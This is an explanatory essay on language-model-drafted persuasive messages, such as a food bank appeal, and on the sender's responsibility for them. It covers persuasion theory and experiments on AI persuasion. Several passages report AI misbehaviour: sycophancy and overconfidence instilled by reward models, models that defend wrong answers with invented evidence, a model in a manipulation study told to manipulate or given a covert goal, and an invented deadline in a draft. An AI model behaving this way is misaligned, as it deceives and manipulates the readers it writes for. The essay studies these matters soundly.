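# Persuasive messages drafted by language models, and the responsibility of the person who edits and sends them

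## What does it mean for a language model to draft a persuasive message?

A language model is a computer program that generates text in response to a written request. People use these programs to draft fundraising appeals, complaint letters, sales emails and campaign messages, which all aim to change what a reader believes or does. Usually, a person asks for a draft, reads it, edits it and sends it under their own name. Duerr and Gloor (2021), in *Persuasive Natural Language Generation*, a review of research on software that writes persuasive text, held that this person is "fully responsible" for the message. Testing that claim requires being clear about what "persuasive" and "responsible" mean, and knowing where the sentences in a draft come from.

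### Where a draft comes from

*Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes a language model as a neural network that has learned from a huge body of text to predict how a passage continues. The network is a very large mathematical function, and training sets its adjustable numbers, called weights. The model handles text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it scores the possible next tokens. The program adds one of them and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the email or essay is complete. The user supplies the starting text, called the prompt, which may include an instruction, examples of the desired style or documents to draw on. The prompt influences the output but doesn't change the weights.

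Training has two main stages. During pre-training, the model makes predictions over a very large collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. In the version Türkoğlu describes, people write good answers to sample requests, and the language model learns to produce similar ones. People then rank several of its answers to the same request, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those rankings. The language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

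A high score means that people would probably like the answer, but the answer may still be false. Türkoğlu recounts an early test of the method in which human raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion weights and this kind of post-training, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and no such training. On tasks that supplied a text to work from, InstructGPT still added information missing from that text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Researchers call such false or unsupported statements hallucinations. Both models are now obsolete, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists occasional false information among the faults of leading systems. Many products now let a model search the web or read the user's files. Without that access, a model that adds a local price or a closing date the user never mentioned can base it only on patterns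 in the training text.

### The food bank email

Suppose a fundraiser at a food bank asks a model for an email to a donor who has stopped giving. The draft is warm and fluent. It includes the claim that £20 feeds a family for a week, which may well be true, but nobody has checked it. It also includes a false claim that the food bank may close on Friday. The fundraiser can send the draft as it stands, change it or throw it away.

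The fundraiser is both the sender and the editor. The sender decides that a message goes out, usually under their own name or their organisation's, and the editor can read, change or reject the draft first. A larger charity might split these roles between two people. The donor is the recipient. The email is a static message, a single text that the recipient reads, unlike a conversation, where the model can answer objections as they come up.

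### Persuading, informing, coercing and manipulating

Persuasion is an intentional attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication and without coercion. Scholars disagree about the word "attempt". As Worthington explains in *What is Persuasion?*, a chapter of an open textbook, the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe counts only successful attempts as persuasion, because "I persuaded her, but I failed" makes no sense. The textbook chapter *A Definition of Persuasion* prefers Richard Perloff's wording, in which communicators "try to convince" and may fail. Perloff's version works better for questions of responsibility, because a fundraiser who emails a donor has done the same thing whether or not the donor opens the email.

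It is unclear whether software has intentions, but this hardly matters in the food bank's case, because the fundraiser wants the donor to give again and asked for the email for that reason. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024) also defines persuasive communication by what the message is intended to do, though it counts reinforcing a response as well as changing one. Under that definition, a thank-you note meant to keep a regular donor giving would count as persuasive.

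Informing differs from persuading in its purpose. A page that lists the food bank's opening hours informs. The boundary can be unclear because accurate information can also influence people's choices. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; March 2026 revision) gives the example of a surgeon who can describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. The facts are identical, but some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the survival rate. A text's accuracy therefore doesn't determine whether it informs or persuades. The £20 figure in the email is part of an appeal, though it would be information in a table of the food bank's costs.

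Coercion works by removing or restricting a person's choices, typically with a threat. Some cases are borderline, and Worthington is undecided about someone who gets to borrow a roommate's textbook by threatening eviction. Duerr and Gloor use "persuasion" more loosely, so that it can include threats. The food bank's email is clearly not coercive, since the donor can delete it without penalty.

Manipulation is the hardest of these terms to define. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuaders, who give people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulators, who bypass that process by deceiving them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by a group mostly at Google, instead treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion relies on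 relevant facts and sound reasons, while manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. The group concedes that the two are hard to keep apart in practice. Their broader usage suits drafted messages, because one email can easily contain both. A claim that £20 feeds a family for a week gives the donor a relevant fact if it is true and misrepresents the facts if it is false, and the fundraiser cannot tell which from the wording.

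Under El-Sayed and colleagues' 2024 definition, the Friday sentence can manipulate the donor even if the fundraiser believes it. The definition applies to outputs, and a text can misrepresent information whatever anyone intended. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from some of the same researchers, instead describes manipulation as "deliberately circumventing" a person's capacity to reason, which a fundraiser who trusted the draft did not do.

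Philosophers have not settled the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts their theories roughly into those that see manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each theory misses some obvious cases. Trickery theories, for instance, miss nagging. Several of them also require the manipulator to regard the belief or reason on offer as faulty, which would again clear the fundraiser. The encyclopedia also discusses Michael Klenk's account, which treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator influences someone while disregarding whether the method reveals real reasons to that person. This fits AI drafts fairly well, since their most likely fault is a claim that nobody checked. On Klenk's account, a fundraiser who noticed the deadline, liked its urgency and did not care whether it was real would be manipulating the donor without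 deliberately lying. The case is harder if the fundraiser honestly assumed that the model had found the date on the food bank's website.

### Who writes and who sends

A model can help with a persuasive message in at least three ways. It can suggest changes to a text that a person has written, such as a shorter opening or a politer request. It can write the draft, which a person then edits and sends, as at the food bank. Or it can send messages itself, without anyone reading each one first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many companies are beginning to put AI sales agents on their websites, and that AI agents more generally can do research and deal with third parties.

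In practice, suggesting and drafting overlap. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) includes an experiment in which people wrote short stories with an AI tool. Of their requests, 38% were for edits such as condensing or restructuring, 30% for full drafts, 14% for opinions or help with the story, and 3% for help with spelling or grammar. A writer can use a model both ways on one text by asking for a full draft and then asking the model to shorten it. Fiction is not persuasion, and the mix of requests depended on the task. Editing requests were relatively rare in the paper's other experiment, which left less room for changes of phrasing.

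In 2021, Duerr and Gloor called the person who will "edit and submit" an artificially generated message "fully responsible". Their claim is about messages that a model drafts and a person edits and sends. Their review, which collects 49 features that may make a message persuasive, expected the software to remain an assistant that proposes techniques and changes of wording, which sounds closer to suggesting than to drafting. The claim does not extend to an AI sales agent that sends messages on its own, because nobody edits or submits the individual message.

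The word "responsible" also has three senses here. A person is causally responsible for an outcome if their action or failure to act helped cause it. They are morally responsible if they deserve blame or praise for it, and legally responsible if a court, regulator or professional body can hold them to account for it under its rules. Suppose the donor gives £20 because of the Friday sentence. The fundraiser who pressed send is among the causes, and so are the model and the company that trained it. Whether the fundraiser deserves blame depends partly on what they knew and how easily they could have checked. Legal responsibility depends on the rules in force where the charity works. Duerr and Gloor do not say which sense they mean.

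### Measuring persuasion

Researchers measure a message's persuasive effect by experiment. To test the food bank's email, they might randomly assign volunteers to read either the email or, in the control group, something unrelated. Everyone then rates their agreement with a statement such as "I should give money to this food bank" from 0 to 100. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including generosity, so if their ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the email must have caused the difference. Comparing people who chose to open the email with people who did not would mostly measure how keen they already were on the food bank.

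If the control group averages 50 and the email group 58, the email has an effect of 8 percentage points. Every reader could have moved by 8 points, or a fifth of them by 40 and the rest not at all, so the effect does not mean that the email won over 8% of readers. Simon illustrates a slightly larger shift, 10 points, with a person who walks into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaves lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

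The size of an effect also depends on what the control group did. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to rate their belief from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about a topic. In two of the conditions, participants talked with a model for at least five turns. The researchers had told the model to use manipulative techniques in one condition, and had given it a covert goal without that instruction in the other. The control group flipped through information cards selected to favour one side. The comparison therefore measures what the conversation adds to one-sided reading material, and the effect compared with no material at all could be quite different. Units also differ between studies. A table of experiments in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a 9-point effect on policy views near a 40-point effect in a sabotage study, where the points are a rise in people's error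 rate.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often convert the result into Hedges' g, named after the statistician Larry Hedges. It is the difference between the two means divided by the pooled standard deviation, with a correction for small samples:

g = J × (M₁ − M₀) / s

M₁ is the mean of the group that got the message, and M₀ is the mean of the control group. The standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread around their mean, and s combines the spread in both groups, giving more weight to the larger one. The correction J is approximately 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants. If M₁ is 58, M₀ is 50 and the standard deviation is 25 in each group, the difference divided by s is 8/25, or 0.32. J is about 0.998 for 400 participants, which leaves g at 0.32, and about 0.96 for 20 participants, which lowers g to 0.31.

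A g of 0.32 is a modest effect. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the email would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The same 8-point difference would give a g of 0.8 on a question with a standard deviation of 10, so it helps to know both the point difference and g.

The food bank wants donations, but people can also rate a cause highly and give nothing. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues added tasks in which participants could commit themselves in principle and then with money. Neither number distinguishes the effect of an email's honest parts from the effect of its dishonest ones. The 8 points might come from the warm tone or from the false Friday deadline. To find out, the researchers would need another group to read the email without the deadline.

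## Which features are thought to make a message persuasive?

Researchers have to treat the Friday deadline in the food bank's email as a separate feature of the text to find out what it adds. Duerr and Gloor call such features determinants, which may raise or lower a message's persuasiveness. Their review draws 49 determinants from 77 sources. They found 29 of the sources by searching leading journals in psychology and artificial intelligence, and the other 48 by following citations. They sorted the determinants into four categories (benevolence, linguistic appropriacy, logical argumentation and trustworthiness) and attached a psychological theory to each.

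### Benevolence

The eight benevolence determinants make a request look worthwhile to the recipient. "Outcome" means naming a consequence of acting or not acting. "Scarcity" means mentioning that something is rare or urgent, and "social proof" means pointing to what other people do. "Regulatory fit" means matching the message to whether the recipient cares more about gains or about avoiding losses. For example, a dentist might tell one patient that brushing keeps teeth healthy and another that it prevents cavities.

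The theory behind this category is cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. When two beliefs clash enough to cause discomfort, people try to remove it by changing one of the beliefs, adding others that fit, or deciding that the clash is unimportant. Suppose the food bank's donor thinks of themselves as generous, and the email reminds them that they have stopped giving. Sending £20 would remove the discomfort, but so would deciding that the food bank wastes its money. The theory doesn't explain why the donor would choose to give.

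The theory also fits the eight determinants rather loosely. A deadline doesn't obviously create a clash of beliefs. Reminding people of their earlier commitments does create one, but Duerr and Gloor call that "consistency" and put it under logical argumentation.

### Linguistic appropriacy

Linguistic appropriacy is the fit between a message's wording and the language its recipient expects. Most of its 14 determinants are small. Amplifiers such as "extremely" strengthen a statement, and downtoners such as "slightly" weaken it. Familiarity is how easily an adult recognises a word, so "dog" scores higher than "cortex". Temporal cohesion means keeping to one tense. The review does not explain when to amplify or tone down a statement, so a fundraiser could use it to identify what can vary in a sentence, but not to decide how to vary it.

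According to language expectancy theory, from the communication scholars Burgoon and Miller, people learn from social norms what kind of language to expect in a given situation. Wording that they like better than what they expected makes persuasion easier, and wording that they find unacceptable makes it harder. For example, a donor who expects a stiff form letter may warm to a plain, friendly note. Duerr and Gloor apply the theory as style matching, in which software profiles a person's writing style and imitates it. This differs slightly from the original theory, because a message that only meets expectations doesn't pleasantly surprise the recipient.

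Some older evidence suggests that word choice matters. Reed's paper on software that generates arguments, *Representing and Applying Knowledge for Argumentation in a Social Context*, cites work in which difficult or unusual words made people less likely to understand a message and then accept it.

### Logical argumentation

Logical argumentation has 12 determinants. These include reason (giving a justification), analogy (recasting an issue as something more familiar), logical operators (such as "if" and "then"), and hedges (words such as "seem" that express uncertainty).

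The theory comes from the psychologists William McGuire and Robert Wyer, who treated the strength of a belief as a probability between 0 and 1. Wyer and Albarracin (2005), in *Belief formation, organization, and change*, a review of research on beliefs, give the equation:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A)

C is a conclusion and A is a premise that supports it. P(C | A) is how likely the person thinks C would be if A were true. The first product is the part of C's probability that comes from cases where A is true. The second is the part that comes from cases where A is false, since C might still be true in those cases.

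Let A be "£20 feeds a family for a week" and C be "my £20 would do real good". Suppose the donor gives A a probability of 0.5, and thinks C is 0.8 likely if A is true and 0.4 likely if it is false. Then:

P(C) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60

If the email raises the donor's belief in A to 0.9, the result is:

P(C) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76

Belief in the premise rose by 0.4 and belief in the conclusion by 0.16. In general, the change in P(C) equals the change in P(A) multiplied by the gap between P(C | A) and P(C | not A), here 0.4 × 0.4. If a donor thinks a gift would be equally useful whatever £20 buys, the gap is zero and the figure has no effect. The email could also strengthen the link between premise and conclusion. Raising P(C | A) from 0.8 to 0.9 while P(A) stays at 0.5 would add 0.05 to P(C).

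This calculation does not depend on whether A is true. An invented figure is as persuasive as an accurate one if the donor finds both equally believable. But if the donor later learns that the figure is wrong, and their other beliefs stay the same, P(A) falls to 0 and P(C) falls to 0.40, which is lower than before they read the email.

The equation has predicted beliefs well in experiments. Wyer (1970), in *Quantitative prediction of belief and opinion change*, gave 49 undergraduates two-part descriptions of nine hypothetical situations. The first part made an event seem unlikely, and the second made it seem more likely. The laws of probability accurately predicted how much the students' belief in a second, related event would change. According to Wyer and Albarracin, such predictions are typically within 0.05 of the beliefs people report. However, the participants had to put a number on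 each belief, which a donor skimming an email does not do, so these experiments are good evidence of how beliefs relate to one another but weaker evidence of what an email will achieve.

Wyer and Albarracin also describe the "Socratic effect", in which people's beliefs become more consistent after someone asks about them. In one experiment, participants reported related beliefs twice, a week apart, and the second set fitted the equation better. This suggests that a message could persuade without new facts, by placing two of the recipient's existing beliefs side by side. However, one study found the effect among Western participants but not Asian ones, and another found it only when people reported their belief in the conclusion before their beliefs in the premises.

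### Trustworthiness

The largest category, with 15 determinants, concerns how the recipient feels about the sender. "Politeness marks" are phrases such as "I appreciate". "Authority" means citing an expert or someone in charge, "emotionality" means using words such as "amazing", and "labelling of issues" means naming the recipient's feelings. "Personal congruence" means fitting the message to the recipient's personality. This is a form of personalisation, or adapting a message to known or inferred facts about its recipient.

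Duerr and Gloor base this category on Fritz Heider's balance theory, which concerns three relationships. In the food bank's case, these are the donor's attitude to the food bank, the food bank's attitude to donating and the donor's attitude to donating. Each is positive or negative, and the set is balanced if the product of the three signs is positive. The set is unbalanced for a donor who likes the food bank but is reluctant to donate, because it has two positives and one negative. The donor may resolve this by becoming more willing to donate or by liking the food bank less. Trust should help because a donor who strongly trusts the food bank will find it harder to turn against it.

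Most successful tests of balance theory described people and objects abstractly, and Wyer and Albarracin warn that its predictions are often unclear for particular people and relationships. For example, the theory predicts that two men in love with the same woman should like each other because they share an attitude, even though they are rivals. The same problem arises with two charities applying for the same grant.

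### The food bank email, sentence by sentence

The table below labels the determinants in a short version of the food bank's draft. Some of the labels are debatable because the definitions overlap.

| Sentence in the draft | Determinants | Factual claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thank you so much for your amazing support. | Politeness mark, emotionality (trustworthiness) | None beyond the past gift |
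| We know this winter may feel worrying for you too. | Labelling of issues (trustworthiness) | None |
| £20 feeds a family for a week, so even a small gift helps. | Reason, causal cohesion through "so" (logical argumentation); outcome (benevolence) | The £20 figure, which nobody has checked |
| You helped local families last year, and we hope you will again. | Consistency (logical argumentation) | The past gift, which is in the food bank's records |
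| Without more donations, we may have to close on Friday. | Scarcity, outcome (benevolence); hedge through "may" (logical argumentation) | The closure, which is false |
| What would you like to know before you decide? | Open-ended question (linguistic appropriacy) | None |

The unchecked figure counts mainly as a reason, and the false closure mainly as scarcity. Neither definition requires the claim to be true. A message uses scarcity if it mentions urgency, whether or not anything is urgent. Duerr and Gloor illustrate analogy with a line about Moses saving all the animals, which is still an analogy even though it was Noah who saved them. The Friday sentence is still false with the word "may" in it, because the food bank is in no danger of closing.

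A fundraiser who edits for persuasiveness could therefore improve every determinant in the email and leave both claims unchanged. They could make the Friday sentence shorter and warmer, but it would still be false. Someone needs to check the £20 figure against the food bank's costs, and remove the deadline or replace it with a real one if there is one.

### What nine writers did

In *What Makes a Message Persuasive?*, Duerr, Lange and Gloor (2021) followed up the review by watching nine people revise an email. They classed four of them as professional-level persuasive writers: a diplomat, an education policy maker, a private investigator and a graduate student in digital government. The other five included a technical support engineer, a medical student and a marketing manager. Each person received a draft of about 180 words that applied for a loan or asked for a promotion, and edited it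 on a video call while sharing their screen and explaining their changes aloud.

The professional-level writers took about 20 minutes on average and the others about 30. The professionals more often adjusted the tone to the recipient's authority, mirrored the recipient's style and added arguments that would matter only to that recipient. The others tended to notice the same weaknesses but took longer to fix them or could not tell how formal or upbeat to be. One professional considered offering the bank more security for the loan but left it out because he could not make up facts.

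Duerr and colleagues concluded that people and software complement each other. People know the history of a relationship, including conversations that were never written down, and what they can offer the recipient. Software can measure tone and formality, shorten a text, add logical connections and estimate a recipient's personality from their writing.

This is weak evidence for a division of labour. None of the nine worked with an AI system, and the conclusions about software relied on earlier technical papers, one of them from 2002. No recipient read the finished emails, so the study cannot show that the professionals' versions were more persuasive. The conclusion about people's knowledge is still plausible. A fundraiser can now paste meeting notes into a prompt, but has to know that the meeting took place and that it matters. The same applies to the food bank's finances, which the fundraiser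 can check.

### Problems with the scheme

The four categories started from "6 ways to persuade anyone of anything", a 2016 *Business Insider* article by J. DeMers. Its advice was to be confident, use logic, make the request appealing, choose words carefully, flatter the other person and be patient. Duerr and Gloor then looked for academic theories to match. Trustworthiness, their largest category, isn't one of the six pieces of advice. They also count the determinants of logical argumentation inconsistently. They give the number as fourteen in the text, define eleven in the table, and list twelve in the summary by adding "odd numbers", which they never explain.

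Several determinants seem to be in the wrong category. Favours and debts come under logical argumentation, though "you owe us" is no evidence that a donation would do any good. Emotionality and threats come under trustworthiness, though threats seldom make the sender look trustworthy. "User beliefs" and "user concerns" describe the recipient, not the message. The categories matter because a fundraiser might take a label such as "logical" as a sign that a sentence is sound.

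Aristotle's older scheme is easier to use. He distinguished logos, the argument itself, from ethos, the character of the speaker, and pathos, the audience's emotions. Modern writers often add kairos, the timing and context. In the food bank's email, the £20 figure is logos, the charity's good name is ethos, the warm tone is pathos and the Friday deadline is mostly kairos. Duerr and Gloor map their categories onto these four, but they connect ethos with word choice and pathos with trust. Most readers would expect trust to go with ethos.

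The more serious weakness is that Duerr and Gloor collected their determinants from separate studies and didn't test them together. They acknowledge that no determinant is enough on its own, that some work better in certain settings, and that the framework may be incomplete. Someone using the list can't tell which of the 49 to try first, or whether any two cancel each other out.

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, tested 15 features together to see how they related to persuasion in four collections of arguments. Their program scores English text on each feature by looking for particular words and patterns. They grouped the features under logos, ethos and pathos, with emotion and reciprocity under pathos and politeness under ethos. Explicit logical structure was the strongest predictor in one collection, where people had chosen the more convincing of two arguments, but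 it had no clear relationship with the outcome in the other three. Evidence predicted success in two collections and was a much weaker predictor in the other two.

Using a finer breakdown into 55 features, the program picked the winning argument 77.5% of the time in the first collection and 59% of the time in another collection of paired arguments, where guessing would give about 50%. These are correlations, so an argument full of evidence may have won for some other reason, such as its length. The scores also do not measure accuracy. The £20 figure would count towards "evidence" and the Friday closure towards "scarcity and urgency", whether or not either was true.

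### When arguments matter and when surface cues do

Psychologists had already tried lists of this kind. Persuasion researchers began by listing variables under the communicator, the message and the audience, and later turned to the mental processes behind persuasion (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999). According to *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986), such lists were hard to rely on because nearly every variable studied, even the expertise of the source, reduced persuasion in some situations, though it increased it or had no effect in others.

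Petty and Cacioppo proposed the elaboration likelihood model to explain mixed results in persuasion research. Elaboration means thinking carefully about the arguments in a message, which people do more when they have both the motivation and the ability. Readers who elaborate a lot take the central route, where the quality of the arguments matters most. Readers who are distracted, uninterested or unable to assess the arguments take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as an attractive or expert source. The two routes are ends of a continuum, and most readers are somewhere in between. Attitudes formed by the central route tend to last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better.

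The best-known test is Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman's *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981). They played 145 students a recording in favour of a compulsory exam in the final year of university. Half the students heard that the exam might begin the following year, and half that it might begin in ten years, long after they had left. The recording contained either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones. The researchers attributed it either to a commission led by a Princeton professor or to a high school class, though the same man read every version.

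The quality of the arguments affected the students' attitudes more when the exam might affect them than when it was ten years away. The source's supposed expertise had a larger effect when the exam was ten years away, and its effect was statistically significant only then. Chaiken (1980) found a similar pattern with a likable source and the number of arguments. Petty and colleagues kept the number of arguments at eight because people can be impressed by a large number of arguments without thinking about any of them. *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, by Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, later reported the same result for magazine advertisements, with sports celebrities as the surface cue.

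The model implies that the best email for the food bank depends on how the donor will read it. Someone choosing between charities for a large gift may weigh the £20 figure, while someone clearing their inbox may respond to a familiar name and a kind tone. A single feature can also work in more than one way. The Friday deadline could prompt a hurried reader to act without much thought, or give a careful reader what looks like a good reason to donate now. Duerr and Gloor also reject a single approach for every case, but their scheme has no rule for predicting which determinants will matter to which reader.

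Careful reading only partly protects the donor from false claims. Petty and colleagues chose their strong arguments from ones that had produced mostly favourable thoughts in an earlier group of students. In this sense an argument is strong if people react well to it, so an invented statistic can be a strong argument if nobody doubts it. A careful donor might wonder why a food bank would close on a Friday, but cannot check its accounts.

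*Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations with language models, found that the models relied mostly on logic, evidence and structured reasoning, while people relied more on emotion, social norms and other people's experiences. If models write fundraising emails the same way, their drafts will suit careful readers but give the fundraiser more claims to check.

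## How does a language model write persuasively, and which methods work?

Software could write persuasive text long before language models existed. Programmers wrote rules to choose and order the points, and sentence templates with gaps for names and figures. A food bank's rule might have been to remind lapsed donors of their last gift and then give them a reason to donate again. The results were stiff, and each new situation needed new rules. But the figures came from a database, so a false deadline could appear only if somebody had put it there.

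### From a request to a draft

A language model works without such rules or templates. The goal, the facts and any description of the recipient go into the prompt as ordinary text, and the model uses all of it to calculate each next token. Suppose the fundraiser types that the donor is retired, gave £20 last March and has not given since, and asks for a warm appeal. The draft will probably thank the donor for the March gift near the top. Further down, it reaches "Without more donations, we may have to". In the appeals the model learned from, words such as "close" often come next, sometimes followed by a date, so the model may write them here too. If the fundraiser had pasted in the accounts, a sentence that matched them would be more likely, but not certain. Many current models first generate some working, which may include an outline or a check of the facts, but they also produce this one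 token at a time.

The program usually picks each token partly at random. It converts the model's scores into probabilities with this formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T, the "temperature", controls how random the choice of token is. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9% when T is 1, and 87%, 12% and 2% when T is 0.5. Because the choice is random, the same prompt can produce one draft with a Friday deadline and another without it.

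Language models appeal to logic much more often than people do. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, found an appeal to logic in 68.9% of the models' turns in simulated everyday conversations, against 22.6% of popular human replies to the same questions on Reddit. In conversations about mental health, however, encouragement was the most common technique. The models rarely or never used time pressure, which suggests that an invented deadline in a fundraising appeal comes more from the request than from the models' usual style.

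### Why drafts sound confident

Post-training also shapes how a draft sounds. When people rank a model's answers, developers usually fit the reward model with this equation:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a nearly constant feature of a model's drafts. Suppose raters choose a confident draft over a hedged one 60% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices will score the confident draft higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The next stage of training makes high-scoring drafts more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds of the confident draft by exp(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a model that used to write the two kinds equally often will write the confident kind about 98% of the time.

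*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty. It does not measure this, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites related findings that longer answers are over-represented among the ones raters choose, and that raters reward answers that match their own beliefs. It also cites an experiment in which models trained on preferences learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. People approved of the models' answers more, although the answers were hardly more correct.

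Some of the style comes from errors in the reward models rather than from human taste. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and models acting as judges on pairs of answers that differed in a single feature. The models favoured the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. On average, the tested features correlated at +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that even the best reward models show biases such as overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

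A confident draft isn't necessarily persuasive. The raters chose the answer they liked better, and nobody measured whether it changed their minds.

### Bigger models and better training

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) provides the main evidence on what changes minds. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The newest models in the study date from spring 2025, so its ranking of models is out of date, but its comparisons between methods are still the most precise available.

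Larger models were more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in pre-training computing power adding about 1.59 points. Post-training could matter more than size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the researchers thought the two were the same size. They would expect a hundredfold increase in computing power to add only 3.19 points.

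Model size seems to matter even less for static messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 720 short messages written by 24 models on 25,982 US adults in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.77 points. A model with 7 billion weights did about as well as the leading commercial models of early 2024, and the best-fitting curve predicted that a model ten times larger than those commercial models would gain less than one point. A fundraiser who wants a single email may therefore gain little by paying for the largest model.

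In the conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two ways of training models to persuade. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.26 points on two open models, which could easily be chance. The other method used a reward model that they had trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the language model generated at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one the reward model scored highest.

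This selection added 2.32 points on the open models, from a baseline of 7.3. It raised a model with 8 billion weights from about 6 points to 9, matching or beating the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain on commercial models was only 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. A fundraiser who asks for several drafts and picks one makes a similar selection, but relies on judgement rather than data on what changed readers' minds.

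A smaller study of single texts, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), found almost the opposite about training. In it, 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. The researchers trained a small, deliberately misaligned model to imitate persuasive arguments, which made its texts change attitudes more (d = 0.30, where d is nearly the same measure as Hedges' g). Training it further to favour the more persuasive of two arguments added almost nothing (d = 0.03). Texts by GPT-4, an older model, were no more persuasive than neutral ones.

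The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Dalmiere and colleagues built their pairs from the same collection of arguments they had used for imitation, so training on the pairs may have added little. That training also changes the model, while Hackenburg's team mostly left the model unchanged and selected among its replies. The GPT-4 result is harder to explain, since both of the larger studies found that static messages from similar models worked. The choice of control group may partly explain it, because Dalmiere's control group read a neutral text, while the other control groups read no message. The smaller study also had only 156 to 176 people in each group and no preregistration (a public record of the planned analysis), and its data violated some assumptions of its main statistical test. I would put more weight on the Hackenburg results, though they don't show which kind of training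 would most improve an email.

### Facts beat the other strategies

The same three experiments compared eight prompts. A basic prompt only asked the model to be persuasive, and the other seven each added a strategy from research on political persuasion. The table's middle column pools all three experiments, and the last column shows results from the third experiment.

| Strategy in the prompt | Effect compared with the basic prompt (points) | Checkable claims per conversation |
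| --- | --- | --- |
| Information: present many facts and much evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Free choice among all the strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate: use rhetoric from parliamentary debates | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms: show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling: build a narrative | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Basic prompt | 0 | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing: appeal to the person's own moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
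| Deep canvassing: draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The information prompt moved people by 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the pattern to information density, the number of checkable claims in a message or conversation. Across the prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

This is good evidence, but not proof, that the number of claims is what matters. The researchers randomized the prompts, not the claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also change the tone or length of the replies. The norms prompt produced nearly as many claims as the debate prompt but was no more persuasive than the basic one. Facts about who else agrees may count for less than facts about the issue. The correlation between claims and persuasion is also very uncertain, with plausible values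 from 0.09 to 0.99.

Moral reframing and deep canvassing may have scored low because a model was using them, rather than because the strategies are weak. Both come from research on people talking to people, and the researchers note that someone may find a machine's interest in their feelings less convincing than a person's.

### Personalisation, conversation and time

In the *Science* paper, tailoring messages to each reader added only 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5, though many people worry that AI will persuade this way. The researchers tried putting participants' earlier answers into the prompt, fine-tuning models on personal data and giving such data to the reward model, and none of these methods added as much as one point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had also found no significant advantage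 in giving GPT-4 personal data when it wrote political messages.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), however, reported that ChatGPT messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential than generic ones, across four studies with 1,788 participants. The larger political studies are more precise, but people may respond differently to politics than to other subjects. None of these results shows how much it helps the fundraiser to mention the donor's own past gift, which is a fact about an existing relationship rather than a guess based on personality type.

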